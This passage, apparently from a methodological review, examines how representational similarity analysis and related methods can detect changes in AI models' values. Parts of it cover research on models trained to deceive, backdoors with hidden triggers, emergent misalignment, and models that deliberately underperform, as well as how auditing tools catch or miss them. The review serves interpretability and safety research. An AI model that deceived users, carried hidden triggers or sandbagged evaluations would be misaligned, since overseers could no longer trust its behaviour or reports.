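The bias can be subtler when there is a real effect. In another simulation, a region responded equally to conditions A and B and not at all to D. The researchers located the region by selecting voxels that responded more to A than to D, then compared A with B in those voxels. The difference was significant at the 5% level in 20 of 100 runs, because voxels were more likely to be selected if noise happened to raise their response to A.

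Kriegeskorte and colleagues found at least one circular analysis in 57 of 134 brain-imaging papers that five leading journals published in 2008, and another 20 papers gave too little information to tell. They don't conclude that all these papers were wrong, since the circular analysis wasn't always essential to the main claim and the distortion may often have been small.

### How many people a brain-trait study needs

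Small samples cause a similar bias even if each study tests only one feature, because journals and readers select the striking results. In *Reproducible brain-wide association studies require thousands of individuals*, Marek, Tervo-Clemmens and colleagues (2022) used three datasets, with about 50,000 people in total, to measure how strongly differences between people's brains correlate with differences in traits such as cognitive ability and mental health. In the dataset they studied most closely, the median absolute correlation between a single brain measure and a trait was 0.01, and the largest that replicated was 0.16.

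The typical brain-imaging study has about 25 participants. At that size, a correlation has to reach about 0.40 to be significant at the 5% level, which is two and a half times the largest correlation that replicated. So a study this small can find a significant correlation only if chance has greatly exaggerated it. Marek and colleagues put the 99% confidence interval for a correlation measured in 25 people at ±0.52, so two such studies can easily find opposite effects. In samples of fewer than 500 people, only about 5% of significant results replicated. Stricter significance thresholds don't solve this, because they select even more exaggerated results.

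Only the strongest 1% of correlations exceeded 0.06. Detecting a correlation of that size takes about 2,200 people for a single test and about 9,500 after correcting for the number of tests.

Spisak, Bingel and Wager (2023) reply in *Multivariate BWAS can be replicable with moderate sample sizes* that far fewer people can be enough when a model combines many brain measures. Marek and colleagues had found that such models performed much better in the original sample than in a new one, but they had scored the models on the same people they trained them on. That method gives a correlation of about 0.5 even when the trait scores are shuffled. With cross-validation, the inflation disappeared on average, and between 75 and 500 people were enough for five of the six traits that Spisak and colleagues tested. With the algorithm Marek and colleagues had used, samples of that size were enough for three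 of the six. The data were unusually good, and one of the six traits was age, which is easy to predict from a brain scan.

Cross-validation keeps estimates from being inflated on average, but results from individual small studies still vary widely, so publishing only the successes would bring back some of the inflation. Spisak and colleagues recommend setting aside a group of people and testing a single finished model on them only once.

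Better design also reduces the number of people needed. Kang, Seidlitz and colleagues (2024), in *Study design features increase replicability in brain-wide association studies*, studied how grey matter volume changes with age. Choosing mostly young and old participants, instead of mostly middle-aged ones, raised the standardised effect size by 60%. The required sample size is inversely proportional to the square of the effect size, so it should fall by a factor of about 2.6. It fell from about 200 people to fewer than 100. In another dataset, scanning each person a second time, later in life, raised the effect size by 156%, while further scans added little. Age is more strongly associated with brain differences than most traits are, so these reductions won't always be as useful.

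Marek and colleagues exempt studies that follow changes within a person or deliberately cause an effect, which often work with small samples. Their warning applies most directly to studies that correlate a trait with a brain measure across people. The political studies by de Bruin and colleagues, with 41 to 44 people, are broadly of this type. These studies used words and videos chosen to bring out political differences, which may produce larger effects than the measures Marek and colleagues studied, but their estimates are still likely to be too high.

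Researchers who correlate a trait with similarity structure across 25 existing AI models face about the same margin of error as they would with 25 people. Measuring the activations exactly doesn't help, because the uncertainty comes from which models happen to be in the sample, and including related models increases it. Researchers can avoid much of this uncertainty by changing a model's values and comparing it with the original version. They can also compare extremes, such as models trained to be very strict and very lenient about lying.

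### Searching for the analysis that exposes a misaligned model

Suppose a researcher has three models trained to deceive users and three ordinary ones, and wants to find a difference in how the two groups represent the similarities between moral acts. The researcher can choose among 40 layers, five sets of prompts and four similarity measures, which makes 800 possible analyses. Each analysis produces one score per model.

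If the scores are pure noise, each analysis has a 1 in 20 chance of scoring all three deceptive models above all three ordinary ones, and the same chance of scoring them all below. Either result would look like perfect separation, so the chance of seeing it is 10% per analysis. The 800 analyses overlap heavily because neighbouring layers are alike. But even if they amount to only 30 independent ones, the chance that at least one separates the groups perfectly is 1 − 0.9³⁰, or 96%.

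Reporting the best layer is therefore the same error as reporting the best six words. The choice of layer can reverse a result. In Qwen2.5 7B, the correlation between the moral and economic positions of sentences was positive at one layer and strongly negative at another. Using a probe, a small classifier trained on a model's activations, adds more choices, such as the type of probe and which word's activations to use.

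To show that a probe detects deceptiveness, a researcher has to test it on models that weren't used to train it or choose the analysis, not just on new prompts. Suppose a probe is trained to tell one deceptive model's activations from one ordinary model's, and it gets 100% on new prompts. That shows only that the two models differ, which any two models do. The probe may have learned to distinguish them by a developer's writing style or a slightly larger average activation.

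This is only possible if the features mean the same thing in every model. The distance between a model's representations of lying and stealing has the same meaning in each, so a classifier that uses the entries of a dissimilarity matrix can be applied to different models. The activity of a particular unit, such as unit 12, doesn't have the same meaning across models, except perhaps among copies of one base model.

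### Keeping the test models out of the choice

Dukart and colleagues recommend nested cross-validation, in which the selection happens afresh inside each round of testing. With six deceptive models, each paired with an ordinary model of the same kind, it would work like this:

1. Set aside one pair of models and a third of the prompts.
2. Use the other five pairs and the remaining prompts to choose the layer, the prompt set and the similarity measure, and to train the classifier.
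3. Without changing anything, ask the classifier which of the two held-out models is the deceptive one, using only the held-out prompts.
4. Repeat this for every pair and report the share of correct answers.

On pure noise, this procedure is right half the time on average, however many analyses the researcher tries in the second step. Setting aside a pair also keeps the two groups equal in size in the training data. Leaving out a single model would make its group the smaller one, which can push a classifier towards the wrong answer. If several pairs come from one family, the researcher has to set aside the whole family together.

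The rounds may choose different layers, in which case the score describes the search procedure rather than any particular layer. If the choices are scattered, there is probably no stable marker. If the rounds agree, the researcher can settle on one analysis and test it on new models.

To get a p-value, the researcher swaps the labels within pairs and repeats the entire procedure, including the search. As with six wordings of a prompt, the lowest p-value that six pairs of models can give is about 0.03, so this design needs at least about twelve models to produce a significant result.

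The simplest remedy is to settle every choice in the analysis before looking at the models being compared. It has to be every choice because Just's team had settled nearly everything except the words and regions. A researcher with no good reason to prefer one layer can also report all 40. Kriegeskorte and colleagues make the same point about whole-brain maps, which avoid selection as long as the test corrects for the number of locations. For models, this means comparing the largest difference at any layer with the largest difference at any layer after each shuffle of the labels.

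Researchers can also use the same data for selection and testing if the selection has nothing to do with the difference being tested. For example, a researcher could choose the layer at which all the models together best separate moral stories from stories about the weather, and then compare the deceptive models with the ordinary ones at that layer. This is usually safer than choosing the layer with the largest group difference, but Kriegeskorte and colleagues warn that two comparisons can look unrelated and still share noise. Running the selection on shuffled labels would show whether any bias remains.

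### When only a handful of models exist

Often there is only one suspect model and a few others to compare it with. Nested selection is then impossible, because setting the suspect aside leaves no deceptive model to learn from. The researcher can still develop the analysis on other models, such as small open ones trained to have a similar fault, and apply it once to the suspect. In that case, the modified t-test for comparing one patient with a few controls gives a valid p-value, subject to its usual assumptions. The p-value is no longer valid if the researcher tries many analyses on the suspect and reports the most striking result.

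If there are no other models to develop the analysis on, the researcher can split the prompts, search freely for differences on one half and test them on the other. A difference that also appears in the second half is a real difference between this model and these others on prompts of this kind. It isn't evidence that the difference is related to deception, because the suspect model also differs from the others in many other ways, such as its training data and ability.

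Such a finding is still useful as a hypothesis. The researcher can publish the analysis with the layer, prompts, measure and threshold fixed, and predict what it should show in other models. Testing that prediction is faster in AI research than in psychiatry, where Just's team needed years to scan a second group of patients. Developers release new models every few months, and anyone with access to the weights can run the published analysis on them.

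## Controlled experiments on AI models with known differences

AI researchers can make two models that differ in one known way, by changing only the random seed or by retraining a copy to behave badly. They can then check whether a measure of similarity structure detects the difference.

### Image networks that differ only in seed

In *Individual differences among deep neural network models*, Mehrer, Spoerer and colleagues (2020) applied the methods neuroscientists use on brains to artificial neural networks. They trained ten copies of each of two small networks to sort pictures into ten categories. The copies of each network saw the same pictures in the same order and differed only in their initial weights. All ten copies of one network, All-CNN-C, sorted between 84.4% and 85.9% of pictures correctly.

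Mehrer and colleagues showed each copy 1,000 new pictures, built a dissimilarity matrix for every layer and compared all 45 pairs of copies. In the first layer the copies had very similar matrices, but agreement fell in deeper layers. They later repeated the test with AlexNet, a larger network. They measured agreement as the squared correlation, which makes it look lower than the correlations in most RSA studies:

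| Network | Lowest agreement at any layer | As an ordinary correlation |
|---|---|---|
| All-CNN-C | 44% | about 0.66 |
| All-CNN-7 | 71% | about 0.84 |
| AlexNet | 62% | about 0.79 |

Changing the seed reduced agreement about as much as training the networks on entirely different pictures of the same categories.

The copies mostly arranged categories in similar ways but differed in how they arranged individual pictures. When Mehrer and colleagues averaged the patterns within each category, agreement between copies in the last layer of All-CNN-C rose from 44% to 88%. The training task rewards a network for separating cats from trucks, but not for any particular arrangement of the cats. If language models are similar, two seeds might both place theft closer to fraud than to charity but differ in which thefts they place closest together. Averaging over several scenarios for each act would then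 remove much of the variation between seeds.

Agreement also depends on the distance measure. In the same layer, it was 74% with Euclidean distance and 44% with correlation distance. The copies were most alike early in training and grew apart as their accuracy improved, so low agreement isn't a sign of poor training.

Mehrer and colleagues advise researchers to study groups of networks, as they would study groups of participants in an experiment. How well a single network matches brain data might depend partly on its random seed.

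### How much the seeds of language models differ

*Predictive and feedback signals differently shape the formation of language representations* compared tiny language models with two hidden layers, trained from different random seeds. Similarity matrices from two models trained to predict the next word correlated at 0.71 on average, and those from two models trained to judge grammar correlated at 0.76 to 0.78. Matrices from a word-predicting model and a grammar-judging model correlated at only 0.08, so the effect of the training task is easy to distinguish from seed variation.

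Copies with similar matrices can still relate differently to something outside the model, such as people's brains. For each copy, the researchers mapped where in the brain people's similarity structure matched the model's. Maps from different word-predicting copies correlated at about 0.86. Maps from different grammar-judging copies correlated at only about 0.12, even though their matrices were slightly more alike than those of the word-predicting copies. Comparing one model's moral structure with people's carries the same risk, because a copy trained from another seed might match different people.

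Parra (2026), in *Language, Not Code Abstraction*, trained 25 copies of GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model design, using five random seeds for each of five kinds of text. Parra then ran all 25 models on the same English sentences. The table gives the average CKA between seeds in the last eight of the twelve layers.

| Training text | CKA between seeds |
|---|---|
| Simple English stories | 0.90 |
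| Machine code | 0.86 |
| C programs | 0.81 |
| Python programs | 0.71 |
| Assembly code | 0.69 |
| None (random weights) | 0.67 |

In these layers, a story model and a code model scored 0.39 lower than two story models, so the kind of text clearly mattered more than the seed. But some differences in training data would have been hard to detect. The C and assembly models, which had learned from the same programs in two notations, scored 0.62 with each other, only slightly below the 0.69 between two assembly models.

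Seeds can also agree because the models make few distinctions. Parra estimated the number of directions that a model's activity really uses as

(Σλ)² / Σλ²

where each λ is the variance along one direction. Three equally strong directions give 3, and one dominant direction gives a number close to 1. The machine-code models used about three directions and the story models up to about 26. A model that placed every moral sentence on one axis from good to bad would probably agree closely with its other seeds too.

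A raw similarity score is easier to interpret when it is placed between two reference values. *Lost but not erased* (2026) used RSA to test whether speech models that learn one language and then switch to another keep traces of the first. It rescaled the scores with the formula used to calibrate CKA by shuffling, but its floor was the similarity between models of two different languages. With a floor of 0.30, a score of 0.44 becomes (0.44 − 0.30)/(1 − 0.30) = 0.20. The study also measured the similarity between two models of the same language, which is a more realistic maximum than 1. If that similarity is 0.70, the same score becomes (0.44 − 0.30)/(0.70 − 0.30) = 0.35, about a third of the way from the different-language floor to the same-language maximum.

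Large language models may vary less between seeds than small models do, because they learn many more tasks. In *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (2026), small models that learned two tasks had a CKA of at least 0.89 between seeds, and agreement rose with the number of tasks. There is little evidence on large language models, since the public set of runs by van der Wal and colleagues stops at 410 million parameters.

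Even in that set, seeds with similar internal representations often gave different answers. Agreement on multiple-choice questions settled at a kappa of about 0.5, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Gender bias scores also varied considerably between seeds, but Van der Wal and colleagues suspect the bias tests are unreliable and the models' biases don't differ that much. Two of the ten largest models were outliers in accuracy, and both had sudden jumps in their training loss.

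Models trained from different random seeds may differ more on moral language than on language in general. Fehlauer and colleagues found that such models converge faster on common words and function words than on rare words and content words, and moral words such as "betrayal" are rare content words.

### Models retrained to behave differently

Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a smaller dataset. It nearly always changes the model's activations, so a change after harmful fine-tuning is weak evidence about the model's values unless harmless fine-tuning changes activations less, or in a different way.

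Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, fine-tuned copies of Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, on four tasks. He compared each activation pattern with its own earlier version, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two patterns point in the same direction. He also translated the patterns into features with a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes each pattern as a combination of a few entries from a long learned list. Many entries have a recognisable meaning, such as a refusal phrase. These are the results at a late layer:

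| Fine-tuning task | Similarity of raw patterns | Similarity of features |
|---|---|---|
| Logical inference | 0.960 | 0.557 |
| Mathematics problems | 0.968 | 0.708 |
| Refusing harmful requests | 0.980 | 0.707 |
| Using software tools (only 50 examples) | 0.976 | 0.873 |

Training a model to refuse changed its raw activations less than training it on logic or mathematics did, so the size of a change doesn't reliably show whether the model's values changed. Chopra ran each fine-tuning once and measured it on examples of its own task, so small differences between the results mean little. Cosine similarity also doesn't compare similarity structure. If every pattern shifted by the same amount in the same direction, cosine similarity could change even though the distances between patterns stayed the same.

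Activations can also reorganise with little visible effect on behaviour. *Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology* (2026) tracked the shape of the cloud of activations during fine-tuning. In three of its four models, the activations changed substantially, but the models still refused only about 2–3% of harmful requests. Their next-word probabilities did change, so the refusal count was too coarse to show the effect.

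**Bias.** Jeliński, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Bias Detection in LLMs via Relative Representations of Hidden States*, came closest to testing similarity structure. They described each sentence by its similarities to 1,000 fixed anchor sentences, which amounts to one row of a similarity matrix. They measured whether fine-tuning had moved sentences about a social group closer to positive sentences, such as "This person is trustworthy", or to negative ones. Unlike an RSA score for a whole matrix, this measure shows the direction of the change.

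The researchers fine-tuned one copy of each model on harmful data and another on harmless data, then blended the two copies' weights in five proportions. The shift in representations correlated with the change in biased output in 15 of 18 combinations of model, benchmark and training method. On one benchmark, after training that adjusted all the weights, the area under the ROC curve was 0.93 for Mistral, 0.89 for Llama and 0.78 for the smaller Gemma. This area is the probability that a random case in which bias increased ranks as more biased on the measure than a random case in which it didn't, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. It doesn't measure how many false alarms a particular threshold would produce.

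The seven versions of each model aren't independent, because five are blends of the other two. So Jeliński and colleagues also tested the fitted relationship on 21 separately trained versions, and it held for those too. The results were stable when they changed the anchor sentences or reworded the sentences about each group. This is good evidence that a measure of particular relations can track a change in values, at least when the researcher already knows which relations to examine.

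Training on harmless data can also change a model's values. In *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained two Qwen2.5 models on 10,000 examples of mathematics, code and general reasoning. The share of harmful requests that the models fulfilled rose from 10% to 20% for the smaller model and from 13% to 25% for the larger one.

Zhu and colleagues used CKA to measure how much the training had rearranged the models' representations of harmful requests, and divided this by the same measure for harmless ones. In the smaller model the ratio peaked at 2.27. In the larger it was 1.25 to 1.50 in the middle layers but only 0.70 to 0.91 in the last ones, so whether the change looks specific to safety depends on the layer. A classifier using the models' activations could still tell harmful requests from harmless ones with 98% accuracy.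 Information about harm evidently remained in the models but had less influence on their behaviour.

Using harmless requests as a control is an easy way to separate a change in values from a general change. But the training did not make every model more harmful, and Zhu and colleagues analysed only the two that did become more harmful. The ratio would be more convincing if it stayed near 1 in a model such as Ministral 3B, which had the same training but did not become more harmful.

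### Narrow training that spreads

Betley and colleagues found that a model trained to write insecure code without disclosing it also misbehaves in conversations unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. It would make a good test for RSA because narrow training produces a broad change in behaviour.

The harmful answers in the training data, rather than fine-tuning itself, seem to cause the misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) trained 104 control models on the same prompts with harmless answers, and their average misalignment score fell by 0.023. The score of one control, trained on secure code, rose by 0.275, but no other control's score rose by more than 0.090.

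Other studies make it harder to rely on the effect or on the controls:

- *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites a replication attempt by Schreiber and Goldstein, who found consistent misalignment across seeds in only two of 12 open models.
- In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026), every fine-tuning dataset made the model more harmful, though some did so much more than others.
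- *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) repeated each fine-tuning with five seeds. In the most extreme case, the harmfulness score of a small Llama model ended up anywhere from 0.73 to 0.82.

Researchers therefore need to measure the behaviour of every copy, including the controls, before they compare activations.

What happens inside these models is less clear. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) found that narrow training shifts activations in similar directions on the training prompts and on unrelated test prompts. The overlap was greater than for random directions, but harmless fine-tuning might also shift activations on all prompts in similar ways. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) provides stronger evidence, from an intervention. In three models with different harmful training, it ranked attention heads (components that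 pass information between words) by their contribution to misalignment. Three of the top five were the same in all three models. Restoring the chosen heads' original contributions reduced misbehaviour much more than restoring random heads in the same layers. The study did not repeat the training with other seeds, and its check on a harmless medical model used only ten prompts. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), however, found only limited evidence of stable internal signs of misalignment.

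It may be useful to compare a misaligned model with its base model, the version its developer had not yet trained to be helpful and safe, as well as with the original model. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) found that a misaligned model assigned harmful text about the same probability as its base model did. If the misaligned model's similarity structure also moved back towards the base model's, it would have lost its safety training rather than learned new values.

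No study of emergent misalignment seems to have reported how far dissimilarity matrices change compared with both a new seed and harmless training. The experiment is simple to design. A researcher fine-tunes several copies of a model on bad advice and several on good advice about the same questions, changes the seed each time, and averages each matrix over several wordings. The results might look like this:

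| Pair of models | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Two bad-advice copies | 0.94 |
| Two good-advice copies | 0.94 |
| A bad-advice copy and a good-advice copy | 0.88 |
| The original model and a bad-advice copy | 0.80 |
| The original model and a good-advice copy | 0.81 |

Good advice changed the structure almost as much as bad advice did, so someone who compared only the original model with a bad-advice copy, and found a correlation of 0.80, might wrongly attribute the whole change to the bad advice. The gap between 0.94 and 0.88 shows the effect of the bad advice. Testing that gap by shuffling labels requires at least four copies of each kind, because with three the p-value can't fall below 0.1.

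### Traits that pass from teacher to student

In subliminal learning, a model picks up a trait from data that seem unrelated to that trait. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) describes the usual procedure, which Cloud and colleagues introduced. A researcher instructs a "teacher" model to love cats, for example, and has it write sequences of numbers. The researcher removes any sequences that refer to the trait, then fine-tunes a "student", a fresh copy of the same model, on 10,000 examples. The student then names cats as its favourite animal more often.

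*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) tested whether this also changes how students represent pictures. In 53 of 56 students, unrelated pictures moved closer to the teacher's trait, which might be an animal, a colour or a style of art. The study then compared teachers that loved the trait, merely thought about it or hated it. All three produced about the same shift in their students, but the students behaved differently:

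| Trait | Named as favourite if the teacher loved it | Named as favourite if the teacher hated it |
|---|---|---|
| Owl | 9% | 0% |
| Crimson | 65% | 3% |

The students' similarity structure showed the subject of the teacher's preference, but not whether that preference was positive or negative. The invented systems with good and bad reversed had the same problem, but these models were actually trained. A researcher who finds that a model's representations have moved towards deception can't tell from this alone whether the model has become more deceptive or more wary of deception.

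### Benchmarks for similarity measures

*ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024) compared 24 similarity measures on networks with known differences. Two of the six tests checked whether pairs of networks with less similar representations also differed more in accuracy or in their individual outputs. For three others, the researchers trained groups of networks differently and checked whether the measures scored networks from the same group as more similar than networks from different groups. The last test checked whether neighbouring layers scored as more similar than distant ones.

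These results are for one language model, BERT, trained to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. The first two rows and the last are correlations. The other rows show how well a measure separates the groups, where 1 is perfect.

| Known difference | RSA | CKA | Best of the 24 measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | −0.23 | −0.06 | 0.35 |
| Individual outputs | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.56 |
| Share of random labels in training | 0.48 | 0.59 | 0.99 |
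| Reliance on a shortcut | 0.47 | 0.38 | 0.64 |
| Amount of altered text in training | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Distance between layers | 0.96 | 0.96 | 1.00 |

The shortcut test comes closest to testing a difference in values, because its models do the same task for different reasons. Klabunde and colleagues added a marker to the training texts that indicated the answer, and varied how often the marker was correct. On BERT, RSA and CKA did better than chance but not well. Guessing would score no more than about 0.29 with at least three groups of five models. Both measures scored a perfect 1.00 on the same test with an image network. The three measures that tied for best on BERT all compare each item's nearest neighbours.

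The last column somewhat overstates how well the measures do, because it picks the best of 24 on the same data, and a different measure won in nearly every row. CKA ranked first overall on the language tests, but eighth for images and eleventh for networks that process graphs. RSA did not stand out. Klabunde and colleagues recommend CKA or a related measure, distance correlation, for language models, but they tested only the last hidden layer, where a few strong features may matter less than in earlier layers.

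*Measuring the Measures* (2025) instead found that RSA distinguished model families better than the other measures it tested. The two results are compatible, since families differ in many ways at once and the groups in *ReSi* differ in only one. Detecting a change in values within one family is probably more like the *ReSi* tests.

*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) found that models with very similar representations almost always supported similar accuracy, but so did many models with dissimilar representations. None of these benchmarks includes models with different values, and no study seems to have measured how often RSA or CKA detects a known difference in values at a fixed false-alarm rate.

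### Searching directly for features that differ

Other methods look for the features that distinguish two models. A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder that learns one list of features for both models. If a feature helps to reconstruct the activations of only one model, it may be a real difference between them. A researcher can then read texts that activate the feature, which is much more informative than a single correlation, such as 0.88.

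Crosscoders tend to miss differences between models because their training favors features that both models share. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) found that the standard version overestimates what two models have in common when their activations differ a lot. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) addresses this by reserving some features for each model. These features can't help reconstruct the other model's activations, so training doesn't push them to become shared.

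The features these methods find also depend on the random seed used in training. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) trained a 15-feature sparse autoencoder five times on the same model. On average, 93% of the features in one run had a close match in another, but the paper cites only about 30% for large autoencoders. Researchers should therefore check that a feature that seems unique to one model reappears when they retrain the crosscoder.

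Most of the known detection rates come from backdoors, hidden behaviours that a trigger such as a particular phrase switches on. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) compared a crosscoder with a sparse autoencoder trained on the differences between two models' activations. The autoencoder's best feature responded to 25% of the inputs with a trigger and to none without one. The crosscoder's best feature responded to 0.6% and 0.3% in one type of fine-tuning and detected nothing in the other. Any feature could detect at most 25% of the triggered inputs, because the threshold made each feature active on 5% of all inputs and 20% of them had a trigger. The researchers also needed to know which inputs had triggers to find the best of 30,720 features.

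Methods that compare weights don't need examples of the trigger. *Watch the Weights* (2025) caught 93–100% of backdoor uses and raised false alarms on fewer than 1% of normal inputs, while a simple comparison of activations gave inconsistent results. This false-alarm rate is for individual inputs, so judging whether a model is suspicious also requires knowing how often the method flags clean models.

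*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) shows that a false-alarm rate measured on one training recipe may not hold for another. Its method raised no false alarms in the original tests, where all the clean models came from one recipe, but it flagged two of six clean models trained at a different speed. After the researchers rescaled the weight changes to a standard size, it flagged none of the six and still caught every backdoored model in a run with 50 suspects. With only six clean models, though, the 95% upper limit on the true false-alarm rate is 39%. A reference group for values likewise needs clean models from several recipes.

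A method may also detect the topic of the training data instead of the backdoor. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) checked for this with control models trained on the same prompts. In one set of models, no method could distinguish the backdoored model from its control. The paper adds that these methods show what fine-tuning changed, not whether the change is bad. They would probably give similar results for a model with a backdoor about whales and a model openly trained to discuss whales.

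Experiments like these are probably easier than real cases. Backdoor examples made up 20–50% of the training data in that study, and *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) shows that narrow training leaves obvious marks. *AuditBench* (2026) tests auditing tools on models with known hidden behaviours. For each tool, another model reads the tool's output and makes ten guesses about the behaviour. This measures how well a tool helps identify a hidden behaviour that exists, but not how often it would suggest one in a model that has none.

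*Diff Mining* (2026) describes a contest in which auditors had to distinguish two models that deliberately underperformed on certain tasks from three ordinary ones. They classified one of the five models correctly.

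## Observational studies of moral concepts in language models and people

Developers rarely release matched copies of a model that differ in one known way, so researchers who want to find out how an existing model organises morality have to give it moral sentences and examine its activations. They also need a list of moral concepts to look for, and most take theirs from moral foundations theory.

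### Moral foundations theory

The psychologists Jonathan Haidt, Jesse Graham and their colleagues hold that moral judgment draws on distinct concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity (or purity). They later added liberty. Their theory predicts that care, fairness and liberty, which protect individuals, will form one cluster, and that loyalty, authority and sanctity, which bind people into groups, will form another.

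Other psychologists dispute the list. Chelsea Schein and Kurt Gray argue that moral judgments largely reduce to perceived harm, and Oliver Curry and colleagues propose seven kinds of cooperation instead. A recent revision of the theory itself splits fairness into equality and proportionality. Brain scans suggest sanctity may not be a single concept either. Wasserman, Chakroff and colleagues (2017) found that physical and psychological harms evoked similar representations in the precuneus. Violations involving disease did so in a different set of regions from violations involving sex.

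This matters for research on models because the usual methods depend on categories the researcher chooses in advance. A researcher who sorts sentences into five groups and looks for a direction in the activations for each group will find five directions, whether or not morality has five parts.

### Directions for five foundations

Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, studied seven base models and the chat version of each. The models came from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families and had between 7 and 70 billion parameters. For each foundation there were about 200 one-sentence vignettes, such as a girl laughing at a student who forgets her lines in a school play. A further 200 or so described breaches of mere social convention. An AI model wrote most of them, in the style of a standard set. At each layer, Yu and colleagues calculated

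direction for care = average activation for care vignettes − average activation for convention vignettes

and did the same for the other foundations. They then gave the models Reddit posts that people had labelled by foundation, and measured how far each post's activations lay along each direction.

Posts labelled with a foundation tended to lie only slightly further along its direction than non-moral posts. For authority, the most separable foundation, a labelled post scored higher than a non-moral one about 61% of the time in the typical base model, where guessing gives 50%. The figure for loyalty was 56%. Yu and colleagues call the foundations "highly separable", which seems too strong.

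Even these figures are for the best layer, which the researchers chose using the same posts. The choice matters because in the base version of Llama-3.1 8B, the order was reversed in a third of the layers, averaged over the foundations. Moral and non-moral posts also differ in topic and length, so a direction with no moral content might separate them somewhat at its best layer. Running the same search on random directions would show how much.

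The evidence from interventions is stronger. Yu and colleagues added each direction to the activations while the model answered a moral questionnaire. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation, the ratings on the matching items rose or fell almost in proportion to how much of the direction they added. Here too they picked the layer by how well the intervention worked, but they then kept that layer for a different questionnaire, about values such as tradition and benevolence, and steered the models from authority towards care. The answers changed as predicted in 64 of 84 cases, though these cases overlap because some of the scores are averages that include others. Only four of 14 models changed their descriptions of their own politics as predicted.

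### Do the foundations form the predicted groups?

Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, compared the directions for six moral foundations in three base models from the OLMo family. He used 240 moral sentences, 40 for each foundation, and paired each with a neutral sentence of similar length, grammar and topic. For each foundation, he trained a linear probe on 32 of the 40 pairs to tell the moral sentences from the neutral ones. The probe multiplies each unit's activity by a weight, and the list of weights is the direction. The table shows the cosine similarity between directions at layer 7 of the smallest model. Unrelated directions would score about 0.

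| | Fairness | Liberty | Loyalty | Authority | Sanctity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.23 |
| Fairness | | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| Liberty | | | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| Loyalty | | | | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| Authority | | | | | 0.30 |

If the theory's two groups were present, foundations in the same group would have more similar directions than foundations in different groups. The average similarity is almost the same, at 0.265 for the six pairs within a group and 0.260 for the nine pairs between groups. The significance test can't add much, because six foundations can be split into two groups of three in only ten ways, which keeps the p-value from falling below 0.10. Reblitz-Richardson rightly reports this as no evidence for the groups rather than evidence against them.

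Yu and colleagues didn't find the predicted groups either. Loyalty and authority were close together in all 14 models, as the theory predicts, but sanctity stood apart from the rest in 12, and fairness was closer to authority than to care in 12. The models came from only three developers, and half were chat versions of the other half, so they amount to far fewer than 14 independent observations. The table above shows a faint version of the same pattern. Loyalty and authority are the most similar pair, care and sanctity are on average the least similar to the others, and fairness is slightly closer to authority than to care. The two studies' results are closer to each other than to the theory's predictions, even though the studies used different models, sentences and methods.

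By contrast, *Emergent Moral Representations in Large Language Models* (Karami, Zandi and Hatami, 2025) reports that RSA on several mid-sized models revealed a hierarchy consistent with the theory. The middle layers best matched the similarity structure of people's posterior cingulate cortex and also predicted how wrong people thought the acts were. It isn't clear why the results differ, but RSA compares the patterns evoked by individual stimuli, which is different from comparing one direction per foundation.

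The directions also depend heavily on the sentences used to find them. Reblitz-Richardson recomputed them in a larger model from 30 of the standard vignettes, five per foundation. The new and old directions had a similarity of only 0.19 for care and 0.07 for authority. Directions for *different* foundations, computed by the same method within the original set of sentences, had an average similarity of about 0.41. Five vignettes give a noisy estimate, so some mismatch is expected. Still, comparing two models' care directions would reveal little about either model if each direction came from a different set of sentences.

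A direction can also exist without much influence on similarity structure. Nearly all of Reblitz-Richardson's probes correctly classified almost every test sentence. But when he grouped the moral sentences by their activations alone, the clusters had almost no relation to the foundations (an agreement score of 0.03, where 1 would be perfect). The foundations can be read out, like the moral unit in the invented models C and D, but they account for little of the activity.

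This may explain an apparent conflict with Li, Teng and colleagues (2026), in *Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models*. They found that 23 models often failed to separate opposed moral categories, or to preserve how typical each example is of its category, and that neither size nor safety training fixed this. A story about cruelty and one about kindness probably share most of their subject matter. Their activation patterns could therefore lie close together even if one direction separates them perfectly. (Li and Teng report the same failure in an earlier paper, but apparently on the same 23 models.)

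### Morality, emotion and word meaning

Moral sentences tend to be emotional and to contain words like "stole" and "helped". A model that recorded only a sentence's emotional tone and topic would still place kind acts near one another and far from cruel ones, and its similarity structure would appear to reflect moral concepts.

The vignettes of Yu and colleagues differ in length as well as moral content, although the researchers describe the categories as comparable in length. Loyalty vignettes average 14.7 words (SD 1.5) and convention vignettes 11.9 (SD 1.8). If the lengths are roughly normally distributed, the loyalty vignette is longer in about 88% of pairs, so the loyalty direction could partly be a direction for sentence length.

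Yu and colleagues also scored the vignettes with a tool that counts emotional words. The foundations were not all more negative than the conventions, so a shared negative tone is unlikely to explain all five directions. But loyalty vignettes scored 0.21 and authority vignettes −0.19, a gap of about 1.4 standard deviations, which means a direction that contrasts those two might reflect tone.

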